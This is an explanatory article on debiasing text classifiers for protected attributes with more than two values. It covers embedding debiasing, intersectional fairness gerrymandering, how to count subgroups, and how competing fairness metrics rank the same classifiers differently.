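# Debiasing text classifiers when the protected attribute has more than two values

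## What does it mean to debias a text classifier, and why did the methods start with two groups?

A text classifier is a computer program that sorts texts into fixed categories. Given a tweet, it may output "hate speech" or "not hate speech"; given a short biography, it may output a profession such as "nurse" or "surgeon". Developers usually collect correctly labeled texts and use a learning algorithm to adjust the classifier until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. Classifiers can help websites moderate posts and help recruiters find candidates, so it matters whether the classifiers' mistakes affect some people more than others.

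A classifier computes with numbers, so the first step is to represent each text as a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The simplest representation, the "bag of words", has one position for every word in the vocabulary, holding 1 if the word occurs in the text and 0 if it does not. Another averages the embeddings of the words in the text. A word embedding is a vector of a few hundred numbers, computed so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Neural networks compute a representation that also takes word order into account.

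A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as gender, race, religion or age, that should not unfairly affect how a classifier treats people. Leaving the attribute out of the data does not prevent this, because other words in the text are still associated with it. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, deleted first names and words such as "he", "she" and "mrs" from online biographies, then trained a classifier to predict the subject's gender from the remaining text. On a sample with equal numbers of men and women in every profession, it was right 65.5% of the time using a bag of words and 68.2% using a neural network, where chance would give 50%. Words like "husband" and "mother" still indicated gender. Debiasing includes this kind of deletion as well as more thorough methods, which change the training texts, the representation, the training procedure or the final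 decisions.

### Whose gender, whose race?

The protected attribute may belong to any of several people involved in a text. In work on tweets it is usually the author's, and in work on biographies it is the subject's. It can also belong to a group that the text merely mentions. De-Arteaga and colleagues point to earlier research in which classifiers for toxic comments produced far too many false positives on comments containing "gay" or "homosexual", whoever had written them. One text can involve all three. If a woman writes a profile of an imam and mentions his Jewish neighbours, the author is a woman, the subject is a Muslim man and the mentioned group is Jews.

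Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, similarly distinguished between the gender of the person spoken about, the person spoken to and the person speaking. Their experiments suggest that the distinction matters. A model trained to recognise the speaker's gender was right about 78% of the time on that task, but only 47% of the time on the gender of the person spoken about. A model trained on the gender of the person spoken about was right 68% of the time on the speaker's gender, so the signals overlap to some degree.

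The difference also limits which remedies are available. Changing "she" to "he" throughout a biography changes the apparent gender of its subject. The same method often can't be used on a tweet, because the tweet contains no word that states the gender of whoever wrote it.

### Two datasets

Bias in Bios is one of two collections of text that recur throughout this research. De-Arteaga and colleagues built it from the Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by searching for English passages that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. They kept 397,340 biographies in 28 professions, from 118,400 professors down to 1,406 rappers. The opening sentence gives the correct profession, and the classifier has to predict it from the rest of the biography. The gender label comes from the biography's pronouns and has two values. People usually write such biographies about themselves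 or have someone close to them do it, so the pronouns probably match what the subject would choose, but De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that the two-valued label "erases people who do not fit within its assumptions".

The other collection includes information about the people who wrote the tweets. *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech* (Huang, Xing and colleagues, 2020) merges seven existing sets of tweets in English, Italian, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish, each tweet marked as hate speech or not. The English part is by far the largest, with 83,077 tweets (37% of them hateful) from 64,067 users; the Portuguese part has 1,852 tweets, and the Polish part comes from only 86 users. Huang and colleagues added each user's gender, age and race, which a commercial face-analysis service estimated (with some errors) from profile photos, and each user's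 country, which they took from the profile location. They avoided guessing these attributes from the tweets, because any difference between the groups might then simply reflect the wording used to form them.

Huang and colleagues use two values for each of the four attributes in their experiments: gender (male or female), race (white or non-white), age (at most the median or above it) and country (inside or outside the main country for that language). The corpus also has four racial categories (Asian, Black, Latino and White), which they merged to get groups of similar size, reduce labelling errors and simplify the analysis. They acknowledge that coarse categories hide smaller racial minorities and people with non-binary gender.

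Later work on several attributes at once made the same choices. *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases* (Subramanian, Han and colleagues, 2021) used the English tweets with the four two-valued attributes. Its other test used only the nurses and surgeons from Bias in Bios and added economic status as a second attribute, separating people based in wealthy countries from everyone else. The method can handle attributes with more than two values, but both experiments used only two-valued ones.

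### The true positive rate and the two-group gap

To decide whether a classifier treats two groups alike, researchers need a number to compare. A common one is the true positive rate (TPR), the share of truly positive cases in a group that the classifier marks positive. For surgeons, the women's TPR is the share of women surgeons whom the classifier labels "surgeon". De-Arteaga and colleagues define the rate for gender $g$ and profession $y$, and the gap between the two genders, as

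$$\mathrm{TPR}_{g,y} = P[\hat{Y}=y \mid G=g,\ Y=y], \qquad \mathrm{Gap}_{g,y} = \mathrm{TPR}_{g,y} - \mathrm{TPR}_{\sim g,y}$$

where $Y$ is the true profession, $\hat{Y}$ the predicted one, $G$ the person's gender and $\sim g$ the other gender.

De-Arteaga and colleagues' bag-of-words classifier recognised 71% of the men who were surgeons and 54.5% of the women, a gap of −16.5 percentage points for women. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data, so out of 1,000 surgeons the classifier would find about 80 of the 146 women and 606 of the 854 men. Only 11.6% of the surgeons a recruiter found this way would be women. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that whenever the rarer gender in a profession has the lower true positive rate, its share is even smaller among the people the classifier correctly identifies. The rarer gender usually did have the lower rate across the 28 professions,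 where the correlation between women's share of a profession and the gap in their favour was 0.85. Deleting names and pronouns lowered the correlation to 0.74.

With 28 professions there are 28 gaps, and in a plain average those that favour men would cancel those that favour women. *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models* (Zhu, Stureborg and Fain, 2023) instead uses the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared gap. Before any debiasing, the overall TPR in the paper's experiment was 80.6% for women and 78.7% for men, a difference of 1.9 points, while the root-mean-square gap was 15.65 points.

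The effect of a high TPR on people depends on the task. For a surgeon looking for work, a positive prediction is an opportunity. For someone who posts a tweet, it may lead a moderator to remove the post. An innocent user cares most about false positives, which the TPR does not measure. Huang and colleagues therefore compare false positive rates as well as false negative rates.

### The original recipe for two groups

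The best-known early method changes word embeddings before a classifier uses them. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied embeddings computed from Google News articles, in which each word is a vector of 300 numbers. Arithmetic on such vectors can solve analogies. For example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". The same arithmetic led from "computer programmer" to "homemaker". Their method aims to remove such associations while keeping the legitimate ones.

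Bolukbasi and colleagues began with ten pairs of words whose meanings differ mainly in gender, among them "she" and "he", "woman" and "man", "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John". Subtracting one vector in each pair from the other gives ten difference vectors. These are not exactly parallel, partly because some words have other uses ("man the station"), so they applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction accounted for most of the variation. They represented it by a vector $g$ of length 1 and treated it as the gender direction.

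The next task was to decide which words should be neutral, such as "nurse", and which should keep their gender, such as "queen" and "father". Bolukbasi and colleagues listed 218 gender-specific words using dictionary definitions, trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the three million words in the full set, and treated every other word as neutral.

Each neutral word $w$ then loses its component along $g$, and the remainder is stretched back to length 1:

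$$w' = \frac{w-(w\cdot g)\,g}{\lVert w-(w\cdot g)\,g\rVert}$$

Suppose the vector for "nurse" has a component of 0.6 along $g$ and a component of 0.8 at right angles to it. Neutralising removes the first component and rescales the second to 1.

The last step, equalising, concerns pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". Even after "babysit" has lost its gender component, it may still lie closer to "grandmother", because the two grandparent words also differ in ways that $g$ does not capture. Equalising replaces everything outside the gender direction by the pair's average. If $\nu$ is the mean of the two vectors with its component along $g$ taken out, the new vectors are

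$$\nu + \sqrt{1-\lVert\nu\rVert^2}\;g \qquad\text{and}\qquad \nu - \sqrt{1-\lVert\nu\rVert^2}\;g$$

The vectors for the two words now differ only in the sign of their component along $g$. A neutral word has no component along $g$, so it is equally close to both.

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested the procedure by generating 150 analogies to "she" and "he" from the vectors and asking ten crowd workers to judge each. A majority judged 19% of the analogies stereotyped before the procedure and 6% after it, and scores on standard tests of embedding quality hardly changed. But the procedure removed less bias than these figures suggest. Sun, Gaut and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, relay an objection by Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg, who found that words with similar stereotypes still cluster together after the gender direction is removed. Clean word vectors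 also don't guarantee a fair classifier. The procedure deliberately keeps the gender components of "she" and "he", so the average of a biography's word vectors still has a component along $g$ whenever the biography contains these pronouns.

Two other approaches change how the classifier is trained. The first adds an adversary, a second model that learns to predict from the representation whether a person is a man or a woman, while the main model learns both to classify well and to make that prediction fail. The second, counterfactual augmentation, adds a copy of each training text with its gendered words swapped, so that every context occurs with both genders. In the version that Sun and colleagues describe, placeholders also replace names, so "Mary likes her mother Jan" yields the copy "E1 likes his father E2". The method is easy to apply, but it doubles the training data, depends on a list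 of word pairs and produces some nonsense, such as "he gave birth". In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, it modestly reduced the root-mean-square gap on Bias in Bios, from 15.65 to 14.15 points, with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Where the number two comes in

Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote their general formulas for word sets of any size and any number of directions, with racial and religious bias in mind. They tested only pairs of words and a single direction, and that version fails with three groups. If the equalising step receives three words, say "church", "mosque" and "synagogue", and only one direction, it can place them at only two points, so at least two of the three end up with identical vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues briefly discussed race at the end of their paper, but they drew one line from "minorities" to "whites", which treats everyone who is not white as a single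 group. Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, later used larger word sets and allowed several directions.

The TPR gap is also defined for only two groups, since $\sim g$ in its notation means "the other gender". Three religions give three pairwise differences and four give six, and the definition does not specify how to combine them. Counterfactual augmentation relies on each gendered word having one opposite, so that "he" and "she" can be swapped. Once "they" is an option, someone has to decide whether each sentence needs one altered copy or two, and many gendered words have no established third form. The adversary is the easiest to adapt, because a model can be trained to predict five labels instead of two, but it still needs training texts with those labels.

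### Gender identity, pronouns and grammar

Non-binary is an umbrella term for gender identities that are not exclusively man or woman. Some non-binary people use "they", some use "he" or "she", and others use neopronouns, which are newer third-person pronouns such as "xe" or "ze". A pronoun is therefore an unreliable guide to identity. In *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, a study of how programs work out whom a pronoun refers to, Cao and Daumé (2019) distinguish several things that research on language software tends to treat as one: a person's own experience of gender; the roles and traits that society expects; the gender expressed in referring to a particular person, as with English pronouns; and the gender in a word's meaning, as in "mother" or "Mrs". These can differ even for one person. For example, some men who perform in drag go by "she" on stage and "he" off it.

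Grammatical gender, which is further removed still, sorts nouns into classes that determine how other words agree with them. It applies to words for objects as well as people, so the French word for "table" is feminine. The number of classes ranges from two in French to several tens in some other languages (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021, *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*).

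The "gender" label in Bias in Bios records the pronoun used in the biography. A non-binary surgeon whose biography uses "she" counts as a woman, and there is no label for a surgeon whose biography uses "xe".

### Why researchers began with men and women

Cao and Daumé examined a sample of about 150 papers on language processing that mention gender. For 84 of them, it was possible to tell how many values the paper assumed social gender has, and 92.8% of those assumed two. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) reviews ten years of research and counts 189 papers on bias, of which 151 cover gender, 57 race or ethnicity, and 36 religion. Of the 151 papers on gender, 138 still use only two genders, and 114 of those 138 list this assumption as a limitation.

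The review finds that the most common reason researchers give for studying gender is that large datasets with gender labels already exist. In English, a program can also use pronouns to label hundreds of thousands of biographies by gender without asking anyone. Dinan and colleagues observe that the existing English lists of gendered words consist of pairs such as "sister" and "brother", so a method that uses these lists starts with two groups. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of German, is still limited to two genders "due to current methodological constraints".

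The way researchers divide their topics may also have contributed. According to *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025), most work on "gender bias" compares men and women who are not transgender, while work on bias against transgender and non-binary people goes under a separate LGBTQIA+ heading. A method for reducing gender bias could therefore become standard without anyone testing whether it works for transgender or non-binary people.

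Adding a third label does not by itself solve the problem. Dinan and colleagues included a "neutral" category, but it grouped non-binary characters with things that have no gender, such as a magic tree. In their Wikipedia data, the adjectives most typical of neutral pages include "tropical", "volcanic" and "glacial", which suggests that many of those pages describe places. The new test set they collected to evaluate their classifiers has only masculine and feminine examples.

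English has no words that mark race or religion the way pronouns mark gender, so a program can't label biographies by those attributes as easily. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought their analysis could extend to race or socioeconomic status if information about group membership was available.

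## Can a classifier be fair on each attribute and unfair on their combinations?

Yes. Take a classifier that has to recognise surgeons from their biographies, and suppose the test data contain equal numbers of surgeons who are white men, men of colour, white women and women of colour. The classifier has these TPRs:

| | White | Of colour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Women | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
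| Average | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Suppose a classifier misses 30% of white women and of men of colour, but only 10% of white men and of women of colour. An auditor who compares men with women, and then white people with people of colour, can find no gap in either comparison.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem "fairness gerrymandering" after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. It occurs when a classifier looks fair on every single-attribute group but is unfair to some intersectional group, whether or not anyone intended it. In their example, a classifier marks all Black men and all white women positive, and nobody else. If the four groups are equally large, half of the men, half of the women, half of the Black people and half of the white people get a positive result, but no Black woman does.

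With four groups of equal size, a classifier can pass both single-attribute checks exactly only if white men have the same TPR as women of colour, and men of colour have the same TPR as white women. Let $a$ and $b$ be the TPRs of white men and men of colour, and $c$ and $d$ those of white women and women of colour. Men and women have the same average if $a+b=c+d$, and white people and people of colour have the same average if $a+c=b+d$. Together these equations give $a=d$ and $b=c$.

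When groups differ in size, a small group can be much worse off. Suppose the data contain 450 white men, 450 white women, 50 men of colour and 50 women of colour, with TPRs of 0.78, 0.82, 0.98 and 0.62. All four single-attribute averages are again exactly 0.8. The TPRs of white men and white women differ by 4 percentage points, while those of men and women of colour differ by 36.

Not every gap between intersectional groups is hidden like this. If the TPRs are 0.9 for white men, 0.8 for men of colour, 0.8 for white women and 0.7 for women of colour, the largest gap between equal groups is 0.2, as in the first example. But men now average 0.85 and women 0.75, so a check on gender alone reveals part of the problem. Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, separate the two cases with a formula for rates of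 favourable decisions. Applied to TPRs, it is

$$I = d - c - b + a$$

The result is 0 when the combined disadvantage is the sum of the disadvantages of gender and race. It is 0.4 in the first example, where neither attribute has an effect on its own.

Kearns and colleagues also found fairness gerrymandering when they applied standard learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites later tests in which common debiasing methods often satisfied the single-attribute checks but left substantial gaps between intersectional groups. However, the main dataset in Kearns and colleagues' experiments consists of statistics about communities and crime and contains no text.

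### Three ways to list the groups

Before auditing a classifier for such gaps, someone has to decide which groups to compare. Subramanian and colleagues describe three families:

- **Independent groups** share one value of one attribute, such as all women or everyone over 45. They overlap, since a woman of 50 belongs to both.
- **Fully crossed groups** share a value of every attribute, such as Black women over 45 when the attributes are race, gender and age. Each person belongs to exactly one.
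- **All partial crossings** fix the value of at least one attribute and leave any others open. This family contains the other two, together with the groups in between, such as Black women of any age.

For $p$ attributes with two values each, there are $2p$ independent groups and $2^p$ fully crossed ones. To count the partial crossings, note that each attribute offers three options: its first value, its second value or "any". That makes $3^p$ descriptions, but the one with "any" throughout describes the whole population, so $3^p-1$ groups remain. If the attributes have $k_1, \dots, k_p$ values, the three counts become

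$$\sum_i k_i, \qquad \prod_i k_i, \qquad \prod_i (k_i+1)-1$$

| Attributes | Independent | Fully crossed | All partial crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, with 2 values each | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Three, with 2 values each | 6 | 8 | 26 |
| Four, with 2 values each | 8 | 16 | 80 |
| Three, with 3, 5 and 4 values | 12 | 60 | 119 |

Published counts don't always agree with these. Subramanian and colleagues give the formula for partial crossings as $3^p$, which includes the whole population, but they list 8 groups for two attributes and 80 for four. Gohar and Cheng (2023), in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, define the largest family as the independent groups plus the fully crossed ones. This is correct for two attributes, but for three it gives 14 groups and omits the 12 that combine exactly two attributes. Kearns and colleagues put the number of groups at $2^d$ for $d$ attributes,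 in a footnote about a policy that protects Black people and women as well as Black women. A family that includes such broad groups has $3^d-1$ members if both values of every attribute count.

The TPR of a broad group is the average of the TPRs of the fully crossed groups inside it, weighted by how many truly positive cases each contains. So if every fully crossed group is within 0.05 of the overall TPR, every broader group must be too. The reverse does not hold, as the example of the surgeons shows. Broader groups are still worth checking because they contain more people, so chance affects their measured rates less.

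### Ten tasks and five attributes

In *Benchmarking Intersectional Biases in NLP*, Lalor, Yang and colleagues (2022) ran the largest test of these gaps in text classification. They asked whether methods designed to remove gender bias also help people who differ in race, age, income or education.

The ten tasks come from five datasets. Four tasks used a survey with 8,395 responses, where the classifier predicted a person's anxiety, health literacy, numeracy (ability with numbers) and trust in doctors from free-text answers. Two more used a dataset of 6,805 texts to predict extraversion and emotional stability. Both datasets include all five attributes. Data from Reddit users supplied two other personality traits, and patients' forum posts supplied a sentiment task; these two datasets include only gender and age. The tenth task was hate speech detection on the English tweets collected by Huang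 and colleagues, with gender, race and age. People reported their own attributes in every dataset except the tweets. The comparisons reduce each attribute to two values, such as white and non-white or older and younger.

Lalor and colleagues represented the texts in three ways: with GloVe, a set of fixed word embeddings, and with BERT and RoBERTa, two neural networks that compute a word's vector from the sentence around it. To debias GloVe, they repeatedly removed directions that helped a linear classifier predict gender. They trained BERT and RoBERTa further to bring the vectors of gendered words closer to perpendicular to those of stereotyped words. They then trained a classifier for each task with and without debiasing.

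Their main measure is disparate impact, which compares how often two groups get a positive prediction:

$$\mathrm{DI} = \frac{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid \text{protected group})}{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid \text{privileged group})}$$

A disparate impact of 1 means equal rates. Lalor and colleagues treat values between 0.8 and 1.2 as acceptable, following a guideline in US employment law. Their published results adjust for real differences between the groups by dividing this ratio by the same ratio computed from the true labels. Suppose 20% of women and 40% of men in a sample have high numeracy, and the classifier predicts high numeracy for 30% of the women and 40% of the men. The unadjusted disparate impact is 0.75, the true ratio is 0.5, and the adjusted value is 1.5. The adjusted value is above 1 because the classifier predicts high numeracy for more women than actually have it, even though it does so less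 often for women than for men.

For combinations of attributes, Lalor and colleagues compared a group with the disadvantaged value of every attribute against its exact opposite, for example older non-white women against younger white men. Every combination included gender. These are the results for BERT on the six tasks with all five attributes:

| Task | Gender only: before → after debiasing | Three attributes: before → after | Five attributes: before → after |
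|---|---|---|---|
| Numeracy | 1.21 → 1.19 | 2.46 → 2.50 | 3.23 → 3.04 |
| Health literacy | 1.01 → 1.00 | 0.80 → 0.82 | 0.61 → 0.64 |
| Extraversion | 0.93 → 0.94 | 1.46 → 1.46 | 1.58 → 1.65 |
| Emotional stability | 1.11 → 1.10 | 1.24 → 1.29 | 1.31 → 1.37 |
| Anxiety | 1.04 → 1.06 | 0.89 → 1.11 | 1.04 → 1.08 |
| Trust in doctors | 1.03 → 1.03 | 1.09 → 1.11 | 1.09 → 1.06 |

The effect is largest for numeracy. For gender alone, the value is 1.21, barely outside the acceptable range, but with five attributes it reaches 3.23, and debiasing reduces it only to 3.04. Lalor and colleagues illustrate the harm such an overestimate can do with a hospital patient who has trouble understanding a medical record after a classifier wrongly rates them as highly literate.

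With BERT, the disparity grows clearly with the number of attributes in only five of the ten tasks: numeracy, health literacy, extraversion, emotional stability and one of the Reddit personality traits. For hate speech, it stays between 0.97 and 0.99. Some of the most extreme figures for GloVe, including a disparate impact of 45 for numeracy, are probably artefacts. Several quite different GloVe classifiers have exactly the same disparate impact values before and after debiasing, as would be expected if they made almost no positive predictions and the ratio depended on the small constants added to avoid division by zero.

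The numeracy results also do not establish fairness gerrymandering in the strict sense, because Lalor and colleagues report results for gender alone but not for race, age, income or education alone. If each of the five attributes independently multiplied the ratio by 1.26, the product would be about 3.2, even if combining them had no additional effect. Comparing only opposite groups, as they do, can also miss gerrymandering altogether. In the surgeons example, it would compare women of colour with white men, who both have a TPR of 0.9, and leave out the two groups with a TPR of 0.7.

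They also report a measure that does not depend on opposite pairs, the largest difference between any group's TPR and the overall TPR. For numeracy with BERT, this difference is 0.03 for gender, 0.15 for three attributes and 0.30 for five before debiasing, and 0.03, 0.15 and 0.32 after gender debiasing. Some of the increase with more attributes may be sampling noise, because the groups get smaller. Still, there is no sign on either measure that gender debiasing reduces the larger disparities.

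Lalor and colleagues also tried counterfactual augmentation and stronger dropout on BERT for the four survey tasks. Stronger dropout randomly switches off more of the network during training. The disparities widened similarly. All these methods target gender, so their failure does not show that a method aimed at intersectional groups would fail. Subramanian and colleagues, for example, trained classifiers directly to reduce gaps between such groups.

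There is less evidence from other languages. *Mapping the Multilingual Margins* (Câmara, Taneja and colleagues, 2022) tested five models that estimate emotion in English, Spanish and Arabic texts, and found statistically significant biases in many systems, both on single attributes and on combinations of them.

### Is this what intersectionality means?

The word "intersectional" comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw. Her *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989) discusses a lawsuit that five Black women brought against General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job when it laid off workers by seniority. The court refused to let the plaintiffs sue as Black women. According to the law journal article *Intersectionality*, the court saw no sex discrimination and said that the women should join a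 separate race discrimination suit whose plaintiffs included Black men. The court considered race and sex separately, much as a single-attribute audit does.

In *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, the philosopher Youjin Kong (2022) argues that most computer scientists have reduced Crenshaw's idea of intersectionality to equal statistics across combinations of attributes, when its main subject is how racism, sexism and other forms of oppression work together. Kong's example is a test of commercial face-analysis systems, which had error rates of 20.8% to 34.7% for Black women and at most 0.3% for white men. Dividing people by race and gender reveals this gap, but explaining it also requires asking why the training images contained so few Black women, who collected and labelled the images, under what working conditions, and whom the technology companies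 hired.

Kong also denies that equal rates are always fair. Suppose 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a graduate programme in philosophy, a field in which Black women are severely underrepresented. If the programme admitted one third of each group, it would take ten white men and one Black woman and reproduce the existing imbalance. Kong thinks a fair procedure might have to give the Black women a better chance.

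This example concerns equal selection rates, but equal TPRs have a similar limitation. If a classifier has equal TPRs for men and women, women's share of the surgeons it correctly identifies matches their share of all surgeons in the data. It therefore preserves the gender imbalance, whereas De-Arteaga and colleagues' classifier made it worse.

Some researchers do take power into account. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) derive the fairness measures in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* from the idea that "interlocking systems of power and oppression" affect people along several dimensions at once. Starting from that idea does not by itself add information about causes to the measures. Kong still counts the work as an example of the narrow approach, because its definition compares the probabilities of outcomes between subgroups.

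A second reply is that computer scientists can correct a classifier but cannot be expected to abolish social injustice. Kong agrees that eliminating oppression is not their job alone, and calls equalising rates among subgroups "a step forward". But researchers can still ask what a classifier is for and involve the people it affects in its design. The dispute is therefore more about what equal rates prove than about whether to check intersectional groups. Equal rates can show that a classifier makes similar errors for the listed groups, but not that the decision it supports is just.

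Kanubala and Valera raise a more technical version of the objection. They simulated five sets of 10,000 loan applications, with no bias, bias from one attribute, separate biases from gender and race, bias from their combination only, or all of these together. Existing intersectional measures gave the separate biases higher scores than the combination-only bias, but this is weak evidence because the ranking depends on how strong they made each bias. Their combination-only formula also changed outcomes just for Black women, which shifts the averages for all women and all Black people, so a single-attribute check would detect some of the bias. A more robust result is that the scores rose as they strengthened either kind of bias, so a high score could mean either that two disadvantages have added up or that the combination has its own effect. This distinction can matter in court because the law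 often recognises a claim only if it can be divided into separate claims about each attribute.

### Where should the subdividing stop?

If women need to be divided by race, Black women may need to be divided by class, disability or sexual orientation. Thirty binary attributes produce $2^{30}$ fully crossed groups, more than a billion, and most would be empty or nearly so. Kong argues that this repeated division leads to a dilemma. Demanding equality among all possible subgroups means splitting until each group contains one person, and the standard then concerns individuals and no longer addresses racism or sexism in particular. But stopping earlier means choosing which attributes matter, and an arbitrary choice of groups is what allowed fairness gerrymandering.

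*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,592 fully crossed groups from a realistic list of attributes, even without age: three attributes with two values each, gender with three, ethnic background with nine and nationality with twelve. Adding groups defined by only some of these attributes would bring the total to 14,039.

Kearns and colleagues accept that nobody can demand equal rates for every conceivable group, because any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the set of people it misclassified. They therefore consider only groups that a rule based on protected attributes can define, and they give less weight to small groups by multiplying each group's gap by its share of the population. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for the people who most need protection. If the permitted weighted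 gap is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population can never count as unfairly treated, even if the classifier is wrong about every member.

Himmelreich and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to statistical uncertainty. A classifier's accuracy on a group of one person is either 0 or 1, so requiring equal accuracy for such groups makes no sense unless the classifier is perfect. They suggest holding every group to the same minimum level of performance instead of requiring equal performance. This removes the need to equalize performance across ever more groups, but someone still has to list the groups.

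Another possible way to limit the attributes is to consider only those that the law protects. Kong replies that the law changes, and that protection for sexual orientation and gender identity is relatively recent. An audit based on an earlier list of protected attributes would have left both out.

In *Intersectionality as a Regulative Ideal*, Gasdaglis and Madva agree that intersectionality faces a regress if it is a general theory about oppression or social groups. They propose treating it instead as a principle that guides researchers and activists to keep asking how existing categories affect one another. On this view, an audit can start with a few groups and add others when there is reason to suspect a problem. It does not need a final list, and stopping for now does not imply that the remaining differences are unimportant.

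Someone still has to decide what to add. Gohar and Cheng endorse Kong's warning about arbitrary limits and want the people affected to help choose, so that the choice does not depend only on which groups a computer can identify efficiently. Data alone can't settle the choice, because some groups are missing from the data. Kong cites the experience of Sasha Costanza-Chock, a non-binary person whose body airport scanners flag as suspicious whether the operator presses "male" or "female". If the system records only two genders, no statistical test could show that non-binary people suffer more false alarms. The hate speech data that Lalor and colleagues and Subramanian and colleagues both used has the same limitation, since none of the 80 partial crossings of its four attributes includes a non-binary group.

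## How should unfairness be measured across many groups?

Two groups have one TPR gap between them. The 16 fully crossed groups in the English hate speech data have 120 pairwise gaps, and the 80 partial crossings have 3,160. To compare classifiers, researchers usually reduce these gaps to a single score. They can compare groups with one another or with the overall rate, take the average difference or the largest, and weight groups equally or by size. These choices can change which classifier looks fairest.

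### Five scores that disagree

Write $T_g$ for the TPR of group $g$, $T$ for the overall TPR, $w_g$ for the group's share of all truly positive cases and $K$ for the number of groups. Five common scores are:

| Score | Formula | Better if |
|---|---|---|
| Average violation | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_g \lvert T_g-T\rvert$ | lower |
| Maximum violation | $\max_g \lvert T_g-T\rvert$ | lower |
| Size-weighted violation | $\max_g\, w_g\lvert T_g-T\rvert$ | lower |
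| Differential fairness | $\max_{g,h}\, \ln(T_g/T_h)$ | lower |
| Worst-group TPR | $\min_g T_g$ | higher |

The size-weighted violation adapts to TPRs a measure that Kearns and colleagues defined for other rates. Foulds and colleagues introduced differential fairness, which depends on the ratio between the best and worst groups. The worst-group TPR does not measure gaps between groups. It corresponds to "max-min" fairness, one of six notions of intersectional fairness that Gohar and Cheng distinguish.

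Suppose three classifiers try to recognise the same 1,000 surgeons, with these TPRs:

| Classifier | White men (400) | White women (400) | Men of colour (100) | Women of colour (100) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.785 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.830 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.680 |

The scores for the four groups are:

| Score | A | B | C | Best to worst |
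|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average violation | 0.045 | 0.070 | 0.050 | A, C, B |
| Maximum violation | 0.135 | 0.070 | 0.080 | B, C, A |
| Size-weighted violation | 0.0135 | 0.028 | 0.008 | C, A, B |
| Differential fairness | 0.208 | 0.169 | 0.154 | C, B, A |
| Worst-group TPR | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.60 | B, A, C |

Each of the five scores ranks the three classifiers differently, out of six possible rankings. A has the best average because its rates for three groups are close to the overall rate, but the maximum shows how badly it does on women of colour. C ranks first on two scores even though every group would be better off with either A or B.

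The ranking also depends on what each group is compared with. The largest gap between any two groups is 0.15 for A, 0.14 for B and 0.10 for C, so C is the fairest by that measure. But B has the smallest maximum violation, which is the largest gap between any group's rate and the overall rate. Most of the surgeons are white, so C's overall rate is close to the white surgeons' rate and far from the rate for surgeons of colour. B's overall rate is halfway between its highest and lowest group rates.

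### Does a small group count for less?

Foulds and colleagues, like Himmelreich and colleagues, object that weighting by group size neglects minorities. In their example, a classifier gives a positive result to 80% of the majority and 10% of the minority. If the two groups are equally large, the size-weighted violation is 0.175. If the minority makes up 1% of the population, the violation drops to about 0.007, although nothing has changed for anyone in the minority. Differential fairness is $\ln 8$, or about 2.08, in both cases.

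Weighting groups by size helped Kearns and colleagues prove that an unfairness score measured on a sample carries over to new data. Foulds and colleagues add that a utilitarian could defend the weights, because reducing unfairness for a large group benefits more people. But they object that this can leave many people in small groups badly off.

Size weighting also makes the result depend on whether the list includes broader groups. In the example, men are half of the surgeons, and B's TPR for them is 0.07 above the overall rate. Their weighted violation is 0.035, so adding the single-attribute groups raises B's score from 0.028 to 0.035. It also doubles C's score to 0.016 and leaves A's at 0.0135, so A now has the lowest score instead of C. Differential fairness does not have this problem, because a broader group's rate is an average of its subgroups' rates and can't be more extreme than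 all of them. Foulds and colleagues prove that a limit on the score for fully crossed groups also holds for groups defined by fewer attributes.

### What does differential fairness compare?

Foulds and colleagues originally defined differential fairness for every possible outcome $y$ of a classifier, and not only for the positive one. A classifier has a score of at most $\epsilon$ if, for every pair of groups $g$ and $h$,

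$$e^{-\epsilon} \le \frac{P(\hat{Y}=y \mid g)}{P(\hat{Y}=y \mid h)} \le e^{\epsilon}$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0, every group gets each outcome at the same rate. The definition resembles differential privacy, which limits how much a computation's output can reveal about any one person. Here, a small $\epsilon$ limits how much the classifier's decision reveals about a person's group.

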